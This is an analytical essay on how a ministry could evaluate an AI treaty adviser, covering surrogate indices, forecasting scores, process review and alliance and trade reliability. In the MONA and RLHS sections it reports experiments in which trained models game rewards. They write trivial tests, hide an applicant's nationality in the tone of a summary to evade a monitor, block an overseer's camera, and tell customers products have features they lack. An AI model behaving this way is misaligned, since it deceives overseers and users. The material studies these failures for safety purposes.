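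Early indicators can also mislead when a hidden cause affects both the indicator and the final result. If two leaders are close friends, their friendship may raise first-year trade and also keep the agreement alive. Past records would then make early trade look more important than it is, and terms that raised trade between unfriendly governments would do less to keep an agreement alive than those records suggested. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, show how to correct for a hidden cause by using other measurements that reflect it, which here might include the number of state visits. For Job Corps, a US training programme, their method came close to the experimental results, while the ordinary index was biased. The method cannot detect effects of a treatment that bypass the surrogates, such as the quarrel over the subsidy.

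Past data cannot rule out the paradox, because surrogates that predicted the outcome under old agreements may predict it differently under new ones. Hsiao and colleagues therefore ask how much that relation would have to change before a treatment that looked good became harmful. In the example, the success rate after a strong first year would have to fall from 80% to about 62% before the new terms lost their advantage. A ministry can debate whether a fall of about 18 percentage points is plausible before it rewards the adviser for the new terms.

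### Partners that know what the index measures

Unlike the jobseekers in California, who had no reason to find work early just to improve a researcher's estimate, a partner government may know that its first-year trade will affect the adviser's score. That gives it a reason to inflate trade in that year, and a pretence is easy to keep up for so short a time.

Suppose, in the example above, that half of the partners that would have had a weak first year bring orders forward and have a strong one instead, but are no more likely to keep the agreement. Of every 100 agreements, 75 now have a strong first year and 50 of those succeed, a rate of 67% instead of 80%. The index still uses 80%, so it predicts that 70 of the 100 will succeed when only 60 will. This is Goodhart's law applied to the surrogate. The ministry's scoring rule has broken the comparability assumption, and the change can't be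 detected in data from before the rule took effect.

The error also raises scores only for agreements with partners that pretend, so it does not cancel out as the general gap in Riverside could. Training would make the adviser more generous to those partners.

An intervention can break the relation between an early indicator and the later result even when nobody intends to deceive. Yang and colleagues point out that some sections of a newspaper may attract only its most loyal readers. If an offer then brings less committed subscribers to those sections, reading them no longer indicates the same loyalty. A firm can study and correct this side effect, but a government that gains from the error may change its behaviour again after the correction.

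### Re-estimating the index

The ministry can keep collecting late results and use them to update the index. *The Boston Globe* did something similar in a second experiment in 2019. It kept some randomness in who received which offer so that Yang and colleagues could keep learning about offers that didn't currently look best. They found some evidence that subscribers' responses had changed since the first experiment, and used only the newer data to set the next round of offers. They estimate that the rules from the two experiments were worth $4 million to $5 million to the newspaper over three years.

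A ministry would learn much more slowly. Suppose 100 of its 200 past agreements had a strong first year, and 80 of those succeeded. Four years of late results under the new behaviour might add 30 more agreements with a strong first year, of which 20 succeeded. Pooling the old and new agreements gives a success rate of 77%, still far above the 67% among the new ones. Dropping the old agreements gives 67%, but 30 cases are a weak basis for an estimate. The first of these late results would also arrive eight years after the behaviour changed.

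The ministry can get an earlier warning by checking, after three years, whether first-year trade still predicts third-year trade. If it no longer does, the index probably needs revising. Athey and colleagues recommend this kind of check. It would catch a partner that brought orders forward and then let trade fall, but would miss one that kept trade up for three years and left in the fifth.

Re-estimation is a good reason to combine early and late scores, but a weaker one for using the index alone, because the ministry still needs late results to learn whether the index works. If it stopped collecting them, it could keep rewarding first-year trade long after that trade had stopped predicting late results.

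### Scoring forecasts

The other way to avoid the wait is to score the adviser on forecasts of events that happen soon. Before a negotiation, the ministry might ask for the probability that the partner's parliament will vote on a tariff bill by March, and by April it would know whether the vote had happened.

A proper scoring rule gives the adviser a reason to state its true belief. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is q and the adviser states p, the expected score is

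q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the adviser does best by stating q, which makes the first term zero. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.30. Always answering 50% gives exactly 0.25.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter language model on the outcomes of real events, using a method they call Foresight Learning. They used news articles to generate 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events days to several weeks ahead. The model could read only articles from before each question's date. A separate model with access to later news determined what had happened.

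For each question, the model reasoned separately to four forecasts. Each forecast was scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, which is another proper scoring rule. This rule heavily penalizes overconfidence. A forecast of 90% scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. Training then reinforced the reasoning behind forecasts that scored above the average of the four.

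Training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, and from 0.243 to 0.198 on 500 later questions generated in the same way as the training set. The untrained model had done hardly better than always answering 50%. The trained model also beat a model from the same family with about seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211 and 0.226. Its probabilities also became more reliable, so events it rated at 70% happened closer to 70% of the time.

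Turtel and colleagues trained on events that were already over, so they did not have to wait for results. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on events that had not yet happened. Each evening their system asked 500 questions that should have an answer the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. It stored a complete record of each attempt, including the model's searches, reasoning and forecast. The following evening it looked up the answers, added a reward based on the Brier score to each record, and trained the model on them. Over eight days, the forecasts of three small models generally became more accurate.

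A ministry could use the same procedure for a lagged outcome reward by storing the record of each recommendation for eight years instead of a day. Han and colleagues discarded the questions whose answers were unavailable at the scheduled time, about 36% of them, and left longer delays for future work. With 500 questions a day they still had enough left, but a ministry with ten agreements a year would not. The agreements without a clear result, such as those the parties had suspended or were renegotiating, might well be the ones in trouble.

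The great advantage of short-dated forecasts is their number. Even after these losses, FutureWorld produced about 320 scored questions a day, as many as the ministry's agreements would produce in 32 years. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, proposed going further by generating questions on a large scale from prediction markets, public statistics and news. They also warned that a model can earn rewards on yes-or-no questions without learning to reason well. In FutureWorld, for example, the models could look up the odds on prediction markets, so they may have partly learned to find other people's forecasts.

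### Why a good forecaster may be a poor adviser

Unlike a forecaster, who only needs to know what will happen, an adviser needs to know what difference each option would make. The table compares two models' forecasts with an agreement's true chance of success under two sets of terms.

| Partner and terms | True chance | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly partner, terms A | 90% | 85% | 70% |
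| Friendly partner, terms B | 80% | 85% | 60% |
| Unfriendly partner, terms A | 30% | 25% | 50% |
| Unfriendly partner, terms B | 20% | 25% | 40% |

If the four cases are equally common, model X has an expected Brier score of 0.158 and model Y has 0.195, so model X is the better forecaster. But it gives the same forecast for both sets of terms, so it cannot help the ministry choose between them. Model Y is badly calibrated, yet it always ranks terms A higher, and those terms raise the chance of success by ten points. A ministry that selected its adviser by Brier score would pick the wrong model. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that surrogates that predict revenue well may still be poor guides to who should get a discount.

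The ministry could instead score how well a model predicts the difference between terms A and terms B. It would need to try both on similar partners, because each agreement shows the result of only one set of terms. Unless a simulation supplies the missing result, the ministry can never score forecasts about the terms it rejected.

Scoring an adviser's forecasts of its own recommendations creates a worse problem. Even a perfect forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.24 for an agreement with a 60% chance of success, but only 0.02 for one with a 2% chance. An adviser trained to lower its score would learn to recommend agreements that are almost certain to fail, and to predict their failure. Lee and colleagues list self-fulfilling predictions among the risks of AI forecasting more generally. The ministry can mostly avoid this problem by scoring forecasts only on events that the advice cannot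 influence, or by using one model to forecast and another to advise. With either method, the forecasting score no longer measures the quality of the advice.

Forecasting skill is still useful to an adviser, because one that misjudges whether a partner country's parliament will ratify a treaty is likely to recommend the wrong treaty. A ministry could reasonably set a minimum standard for forecasting accuracy and use other criteria to choose among the models that meet it.

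### Forecasts over many years

Training on near events would be more valuable if accuracy in forecasting weeks ahead carried over to forecasting years ahead. Neither Turtel and colleagues nor Han and colleagues tested whether it does. Their questions covered a few weeks at most, about a hundredth of the ministry's eight-year lag.

The best evidence on how well people forecast comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he analysed about 28,000 forecasts by 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On average they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance on forecasts five years ahead. The book also describes superforecasters, amateurs who did consistently well in a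 tournament run for US intelligence agencies, but most of the tournament's questions were about events less than a year away.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. They chose subjects that change slowly to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where specialists had no advantage even at short range. Short-dated forecasts are therefore somewhat useful for judging long-term advice. If an adviser cannot beat a simple statistical rule at predicting a partner's behaviour over the next six months, a ministry has little reason to trust the adviser's view of the next eight years.

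## The case for judging the advice before its results are known

Process review grades the advice itself, whereas late results and early indicators grade an adviser by events that follow its advice. An experienced diplomat who reads a draft treaty can often see on the day it arrives that a clause is unenforceable, or that the adviser has misread the partner's constitution. Supporters of process review want the ministry to turn such judgements into scores. They object to grading by results mainly because nobody can say which advice caused them, and because results depend on luck as well as the quality of the decision.

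### Checking the steps

Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that the consequences of a diplomatic decision may take months or years to unfold, may involve actors nobody had considered, and are hard to attribute to any single choice. They conclude that governments should examine an AI system's intermediate steps and decision logic before and during its use, instead of trying to verify outcomes afterwards. To make this practical, they divide foreign-policy work into smaller tasks whose products a reviewer can check.

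| Task | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Mapping actors and their constraints | Completeness, sources, and whether the map marks what is uncertain |
| Detecting signs of escalation | Calibration, false alarms, and resistance to deliberately misleading evidence |
| Generating policy options | Trade-offs, legality, and whether the list includes non-escalatory options |
| Reviewing draft language | Accuracy of citations, and handling of ambiguous clauses and obligations |
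| Tracking compliance | Consistency over time, and handling of sources that conflict |

For a ministry with ten agreements a year, checks like these could produce hundreds of small scores within days of the advice. But advice can pass every check and still be bad, because a complete, well-sourced and legal set of terms may offer the partner far too much. Pozniak and Sania partly allow for this by asking for each scoring scheme to specify what reviewers can check directly, what experts must judge, and what nobody can settle within the test. They also want evaluations to consider the quality of both outcomes and process, and they criticise simulated negotiations for rarely testing how long the agreed terms would last.

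A ministry that wanted to adopt this approach would find little research to build on. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records published between 2018 and April 2026 and found 12 papers that evaluate AI on statecraft. Five deal with real-world statecraft and seven with stand-ins such as the board game Diplomacy. Pozniak and Sania screened only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed some papers, and they could not cover classified evaluations inside governments.

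### Sound decisions that turn out badly

Late results depend partly on luck. Suppose terms A have a 70% chance of lasting eight years and terms B have a 40% chance. If the ministry tries each once, A will score higher 42% of the time, B will score higher 12% of the time, and they will tie the other 46%. If the ministry picks the higher scorer and tosses a coin after a tie, it will choose correctly 65% of the time. A reviewer who recognises the better terms more often than that is more reliable than this pair of results, and gives an answer eight years sooner.

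People also tend to judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. His physician went ahead with the operation. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions. Across seven such pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher when the outcome was good than when it was bad.

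In another of their experiments, participants imagined that a fellow student was betting for both of them on cards from an ordinary deck and a deck of unknown composition. In one version, the student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched. Switching made sense after a losing card, which suggested the unknown deck was poor, but was a mistake after a winning card. Yet 12 of the 29 participants who read about losses became less willing to let the student choose for them again, compared with one of the 29 who read about wins.

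In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a larger gap than in the original. Even people who said that outcomes should not count showed the bias.

Officials who review a treaty after it has collapsed will probably judge the adviser too harshly. Reviewers who score the advice on the day it arrives cannot make this mistake, because they do not yet know the outcome. An automatic score of 1 if the treaty holds and 0 if it collapses involves no human bias. It penalises sound advice that fails, but the effect of luck averages out over enough agreements.

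Baron and Hershey also wrote that outcomes are fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A bad result may then reveal something about the decision, which matters most when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. Their participants had all the relevant information, but a ministry's reviewers may not, because an AI adviser that has read 10,000 documents can leave an awkward one out of its brief. Outcome bias is therefore a strong argument for process review only if the reviewers can see what the adviser saw.

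### Training on approval alone

Process review can serve as a training score as well as a check. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this, developed at Google DeepMind and called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because each step is trained without regard to anything that happens later. The approval is non-myopic because an overseer scores each step by how useful it is likely to be in the future.

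Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the system to choose, at step t, the action that maximises the expected value of

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. MONA trains it to maximise

r(t) + approval(t)

In a trade negotiation, the adviser would first recommend an opening offer. Reviewers would estimate how much that offer improves the ministry's prospects, without seeing the partner's reply, and training would reinforce the recommendation according to their estimate. After the partner replied, the adviser would recommend a response, which the reviewers would score separately. Nothing that happened after the opening offer, whether a week or eight years later, would change its score.

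MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through a combination of steps that each look acceptable. Suppose the adviser helps to define "sustained trade" in the spring and recommends terms in the autumn. Ordinary training would reinforce any spring definition that made it easy for the autumn terms to pass. Under MONA, the definition is rewarded only if the reviewers think it is a good one.

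Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three artificial settings, using the same rewards for MONA and ordinary training. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial, so its code passed them but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the held-back ones.

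In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application, then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures, and the monitor rarely detected this. The model trained with MONA performed about as well as a model can without using nationality.

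The third setting was a simple grid in which a program had to push one block into a hole in view of a camera. Ordinary training produced a program that blocked the camera and then scored twice. The MONA program pushed in one block, as intended.

A drawback of MONA is that the system cannot learn a good strategy that its overseers fail to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. In the loan setting, a system trained the ordinary way also scored higher than one trained with MONA, though only by using information it was supposed to ignore. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, which they think developers can still monitor and correct. They present it as preparation for much more capable ones.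 A ministry that used MONA would give up unconventional agreements that its own diplomats would have rejected. The size of that loss depends on how often such agreements are better than they look.

### Keeping results out of the approval

Farquhar and colleagues found that letting reviewers see how the advice worked out can undo the method, even though it may seem a natural way to improve their estimates. In the loan setting, they replaced the overseer's opinion of each summary with the quality of the decision that a separate, unchanging model made after reading it. The system soon learned to hide nationality in its summaries again, because this led the other model to make decisions that scored better.

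They therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much each depends on real outcomes. The safest is for overseers to ask whether a step would help them carry out the plan themselves. The next three are predicting the step's value, delegating that prediction to a research team or prediction market, and simulating outcomes. The last is to wait for the real result and score the step by it, as a lagged outcome reward does. This amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

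Real reviewers also make mistakes. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval in the grid setting, the fully short-sighted program became less reliable, but letting it plan some steps ahead still gave good performance without cheating. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The program behaved as intended 99.9% of the time with perfect approval, but only 11.9% of the time with the best learned overseer. With that learned overseer it never cheated, but it mostly failed at the task. Heath attributes the failure to too little training, since that run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The absence of cheating doesn't show that learned approval is safe, because a program that can barely do the task may not have found the way to cheat.

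### Showing reviewers a simulated future

MONA removes an adviser's incentive to act now to raise a later score, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves an incentive to persuade the overseer. The adviser can win more approval by recommending better terms or by making ordinary terms sound better.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied how serious this problem is and proposed a remedy. Developers often train chatbots on ratings that people give straight after a conversation. To rate advice at that point, a person has to predict how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence the prediction. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the evaluator sees a simulated outcome first:

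1. A chatbot advises a user, who makes a decision.
2. Another model simulates what follows from that decision.
3. An evaluator who has seen both the conversation and the simulated outcome compares it with another such case and picks the better one.
4. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the preferred kind of advice.

Liang and colleagues tried this in three consultancy settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each, the chatbot could see the features of three options, but the user had to ask about them. Language models played the users and evaluators during training. True utility was 0 if the user chose nothing and −1 if the chosen option failed the user's requirement. If the option met the requirement, utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable option earned 1.

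In the shopping setting, ordinary feedback raised one chatbot's satisfaction ratings to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true utility fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to tell customers that products had features they lacked. With simulated outcomes, ratings reached only 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. Satisfaction and utility also diverged under ordinary feedback in the restaurant and course settings, and simulated outcomes again improved utility.

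They then tested two trained shopping chatbots on 200 people. Participants received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, questioned one of the chatbots, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

| | Ordinary feedback | Hindsight simulation |
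|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a ministry that relied on its diplomats' immediate ratings might be unable to tell a good adviser from a misleading one. Trained reviewers with time to check sources should be harder to mislead than shoppers, but they would also face a more capable adviser and claims harder to check than a screen resolution.

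The simulation did not have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues used a much smaller model to simulate outcomes, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71. They attribute this to the simulator never reading the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting them, even if the simulator is sometimes wrong.

How far ahead to simulate is a separate question. Liang and colleagues proved that stopping after N further periods can distort the comparison between two pieces of advice by at most

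γ^(N+1) × D ÷ (1 − γ)

where D is the difference between the best and worst possible value of a single period. If γ is 0.9 a year and D is 1, the limit is 9 for a simulation of the current year only, 3.9 after eight more years and 1.1 after 20. A longer simulation leaves less out, but this calculation assumes that the simulated years are accurate, which becomes less likely the further ahead they are.

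### Partners that misrepresent themselves

A partner government may misrepresent its intentions because it wants better terms, a problem that doesn't arise with a fact like a television's resolution. Pozniak and Sania count such misrepresentation among the features that make foreign policy hard to evaluate, and it also makes outcomes hard to simulate.

Suppose 70% of partners are sincere, and the adviser can recommend giving a concession at signing or in yearly instalments.

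| | Concession at signing | Yearly instalments |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of lasting with a sincere partner | 90% | 85% |
| Chance of lasting with an insincere partner | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of lasting overall | 69% | 77.5% |

Making the concession in instalments is better advice than making it at signing. But a simulator built on partners' public assurances would count nearly all partners as sincere, and it would rate the concession at signing higher whenever its estimate of the sincere share was above about 89%. Reviewers who believed the same assurances would make the same mistake, so using both the simulator and reviewers would not prevent it.

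The independence that protected the shopping chatbot from its simulator's errors is also weaker here. A simulator can ignore an adviser's claim that an agreement will last, but it needs the agreement's terms to predict their results. Training would then favour terms that the simulator mistakenly rates highly. If it overrated inspection clauses, for example, the adviser would learn to recommend agreements that depended on inspections.

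In a related objection to RLHS, Farquhar and colleagues argue that showing overseers the consequences of advice again allows multi-step reward hacking, as in the loan setting. They also argue that estimates made without seeing consequences will be safer for future systems that surpass human abilities. For persuasive single answers, they would rely on other ways of improving oversight. The RLHS work tested a shopping chatbot that misled a customer about one purchase, while Farquhar and colleagues tested a loan model that coordinated two steps. A ministry has both problems, since each recommendation comes with a persuasive brief and the adviser works on many linked decisions. Simulated consequences seem most useful for narrow questions that the partner cannot influence, such as how a tariff cut would affect the ministry's own customs revenue.

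### Rubrics for forecasting agents

Giving reviewers a rubric, a fixed list of criteria with points for each, can also make them harder to persuade. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric to train a 35-billion-parameter model that searches the web and forecasts events. Unlike the training on resolved forecasts described earlier, this training never used how the events turned out.

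Researchers studying forecasts by AI agents had two reasons for distrusting results. Questions often take weeks or months to resolve, and a lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-reasoned forecast. They examined 150 attempts by leading agents at 30 live questions and found that attempts with flawed reasoning picked the right outcome about as often as attempts with no detected flaws. They take this as evidence that outcomes cannot reveal bad reasoning. It could also mean that the flaws they looked for do little harm to forecasts, and 30 questions are too few to rule that out.

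Their model works in segments, each following one line of research. At the end of a segment, it records its evidence and current probabilities, discards the rest and starts the next segment from that record. A second model then scores the segment on its searches, use of evidence, inference, probabilities and record-keeping, with up to six points for each. A segment with 21 of the 30 points receives a reward of 0.70, while one with a serious violation, such as an invented fact, receives −1. The scoring model is given only the information available at that point in the research.

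The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better, on two sets of questions. One is ForecastBench, which takes its questions from markets and public statistics, and the other comes from the prediction market Polymarket.

| Version of the model | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Trained to imitate examples of segmented research | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Then trained on rubric rewards | 0.151 | 0.147 |
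| Market prices | – | 0.134 |

Part of the improvement came from working in segments, which lowered the model's Polymarket score from 0.221 to 0.193 before the training began. The training never rewarded a correct result, because Chai and colleagues also ignored whether the forecasts had come true when choosing examples for the model to imitate. Most of the improvement on the Polymarket questions came before the rubric rewards. The final model beat several much larger models but not the market, whose prices combine the judgements of many traders.

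The rubric did not improve the model in every training setup. When Chai and colleagues used the same training algorithm without segments, giving one reward for the whole attempt, accuracy on the Polymarket questions fell from 69.8% for the untrained model to 65.1%. A second algorithm improved the model without segments. They could find this out within days because the Polymarket questions resolved quickly, whereas a ministry that chose the wrong setup might not find out for eight years.

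### When a biased review is better than a late result

Chai and colleagues also worked out how inaccurate a rubric can be and still give a better training signal than the final result. A perfect rubric would score each segment by how much it changed the expected result, which would push training in the same direction on average but with less noise. An imperfect one still has an advantage for a single segment if

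typical rubric error < noise from the final result − noise from a perfect rubric

where all three are measured by their effect on the training adjustment.

As a rough example, suppose 60% of the ministry's agreements succeed. A single score of 1 or 0 then has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49. If different terms typically change the true chance of success by 0.10, reviewers could misjudge that chance by as much as 0.39 and still be more useful than one late result. Most competent diplomats would probably meet this very low standard.

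Process review is strongest when results are few, and late results become more valuable as they accumulate, provided that the agreements are similar enough to average. Suppose the reviewers consistently overrate one kind of agreement, such as those with strict arbitration clauses, by ten percentage points. Scoring a hundred more of them will not reduce that error, but the random error in an average of late results shrinks with each result and also falls to ten points after about 24 results for that kind of agreement.

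Reviewers who never see results may also keep the same biases for decades. A ministry could teach them using the outcomes of agreements that the adviser had no part in, so the adviser's own results would not affect whether reviewers approve its advice.

Evidence from human forecasters also counts against relying on process alone. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people and randomly assigned them to be accountable for their methods, their accuracy, both or neither. Those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable only for their methods. People who know their accuracy will be checked can take more care from the start, as a banker with a deferred bonus can, and in a ten-month tournament they can also learn from questions that have already resolved. An adviser trained on eight-year results would have neither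 advantage at first, so the finding supports scoring forecasts that resolve soon more than it supports waiting eight years.

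## Whether a partner state can fake a lasting alliance or years of trade

The case for waiting holds only if a partner cannot easily fake years of cooperation. That depends on what the ministry counts as cooperation. The usual proposals are to check that an alliance has lasted or that trade has continued. An unreliable ally can keep an alliance formally in force for decades with almost no effort. Trade is harder to fake, although firms have done it on a large scale, and a government can time real purchases to suit a deadline.

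### Whether allies fight when a treaty requires it

The strictest test of an alliance is whether its members keep their promises when war comes. Estimates of how often they do vary widely. Studies from the 1980s found that states joined their allies in only about a quarter of cases. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) put the figure at 74.5% for 1816 to 1945.

Most of that difference comes from reading the treaties. Many apply only against a particular enemy or in one region, and some require no more than neutrality. The older studies looked only at whether an ally joined the war, so an ally that stayed out could look unreliable even if it had never promised to fight. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) gives the example of the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, which obliged the United States to defend its members only against communist aggression.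 When member Pakistan went to war with India in 1971, that treaty did not require American help, although a separate 1959 agreement did.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, applied a similar method to a longer period, from 1816 to 2003, and found that states kept only 50% of their commitments. The Cato Institute (2023) cites estimates of 66% before the Second World War and 22% since. The fall is even steeper for defence pacts, in which states promise military help to an ally under attack. Storm's figures from Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data imply that allies kept 36 of 59 such promises before 1945 (61%) and six of 43 afterwards (14%).

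The most recent estimate falls between the two. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, used updated data and several sets of counting rules, and concluded that allies fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances that wars triggered over two centuries. They found lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but attributed the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases.

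A few cases can have this effect because one war may count several times. In 1969 El Salvador and Honduras fought a short war while the United States had treaty commitments to defend both. It could not have defended one without fighting the other, but Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data still record two unfulfilled American commitments.

Their definition of joining a war also matters. A state must contribute at least 1,000 troops or lose at least 100 people in battle. By that standard, the United States fulfilled none of its alliance commitments between 1945 and 2003. Storm objects that the standard does not count weapons, bases or a limited use of force, any of which might end a crisis before it becomes a war. Nearly all of America's two-party defence treaties commit the parties only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", which may not require troops.

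A ministry would have to settle the same questions before it could score an adviser. An ally that sent weapons but no soldiers would earn 1 under a broad definition and 0 under a strict one. A partner that knew the strict definition could try to meet it by sending 1,000 soldiers to a quiet part of the front.

### Alliances that war never tests

By Storm's count, war tested only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003, compared with 53% of those active in the earlier period. NATO counts as untested. It has invoked its mutual defence clause once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the data exclude that case because the attacker was not a state.

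The alliances that face a test are also unlikely to be typical, because an aggressor has good reason to choose a victim whose allies look unreliable. Suppose that 70 out of 100 allies are sincere and would fight 90% of the time, while the other 30 would fight 10% of the time. If war came to all 100 alliances, 66 allies would fight. But suppose aggressors attack only 10% of the states with a sincere ally and 40% of those with an insincere one. That makes 19 wars, and allies fight in about 39% of them, so the record would make allies in general look much less reliable than they are.

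The other 81 alliances in this example continue. If the ministry measures whether an alliance is still in force after eight years, all 81 score 1, including 18 with insincere allies. Sincere allies make up 78% of this group, compared with 70% at the start, but that small gain in information comes from the aggressors' choices, not from the alliances lasting. An insincere ally could earn its score by doing nothing for eight years. The case for waiting depends on pretending being a burden each year, and here that burden is close to zero.

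### How alliances end

Survival is a poor measure for other reasons too. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) examines how 304 bilateral alliances from 1816 to 1989 ended.

| What happened to the alliance | Number |
|---|---|
| A member broke a major provision or withdrew early | 105 |
| The members renegotiated their main obligations | 75 |
| It ran until its scheduled end | 47 |
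| A member lost its independence to an outside power | 33 |
| It was still in force in 2001, or a new alliance had continued the same obligations | 44 |

Just over a third of the alliances ended in violation. The alliances that ended had lasted 9.3 years on average, and those that ran to their scheduled end had the shortest average life. A ministry that scored survival at eight years would give 0 to a five-year alliance that served its purpose and expired, and 1 to an alliance that a member betrayed in its ninth year. Leeds and Savun conclude that duration "is not a good proxy for the reliability of commitments".

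Leeds and Savun's records also depend largely on what governments say. If both members confirm that an alliance continues, Leeds and Savun treat it as continuing, even after an apparent violation. Kenya had a mutual defence pact with Ethiopia but took no active part when Ethiopia fought Somalia in 1977–78. The two governments reaffirmed the pact after the war, so it counts as still in force. This is a reasonable rule for historians, but it lets a partner protect its score with a joint statement.

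A ministry might instead try to identify reliable partners by their characteristics. *Terminating Alliances*, the published version of Leeds and Savun's study, found that states were less likely to abandon an alliance in violation of its terms if they were democracies or if the alliance also covered other matters, such as trade. Abandonment was more likely after changes such as a shift in a member's power. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* (Nieman and Gibler, 2023) disputes the finding about democracy. It argues that reliability depends on the strategic situation and on opportunities to go back on a promise, whatever a country's domestic institutions. It notes that Poland increased its military budget by 60% after Russia invaded Ukraine, even though the American president had pledged to defend all NATO territory.

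Peacetime contributions are probably a better measure than the alliance's survival or the partner's form of government. A ministry could count what a partner spends on shared bases, joint exercises and stocks of ammunition. An insincere partner would have to keep paying for these, and some, such as ammunition already in the ministry's own depots, would remain useful if the partner deserted. These contributions still would not show that the partner would fight, because it might value joint exercises for the training and have no intention of risking its troops.

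### False invoices and goods sent in circles

Trade leaves more evidence than an alliance because goods cross a border and somebody pays for them, but traders can still inflate the figures. A seller and buyer can use a false invoice to declare more than the goods are worth. They might declare $15 million for machines worth $10 million, and the seller would quietly return the extra $5 million. Traders can also send real goods in circles. If the same $10 million consignment of computer chips crosses a border ten times, it adds $100 million to recorded trade, and the traders pay only for transport and paperwork.

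Comparing the two countries' customs records can expose some faked trade. This is called mirror statistics, because each shipment should appear as an export in one country's records and as an import in the other's. Suppose the partner records $600 million of exports to the ministry's country, but customs officers there record only $430 million of imports. The import figure should normally be slightly higher, since it usually includes freight and insurance, so the unexplained gap is at least $170 million.

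Some gaps between two countries' trade records have innocent explanations. Goods may leave in December and arrive in January, or pass through a third country that one side records as their origin. Other gaps come from tax evasion, which usually makes trade look smaller. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, Fisman and Wei (2004) compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong and found that evasion was about 3% higher for each extra percentage point of Chinese tax on a product.

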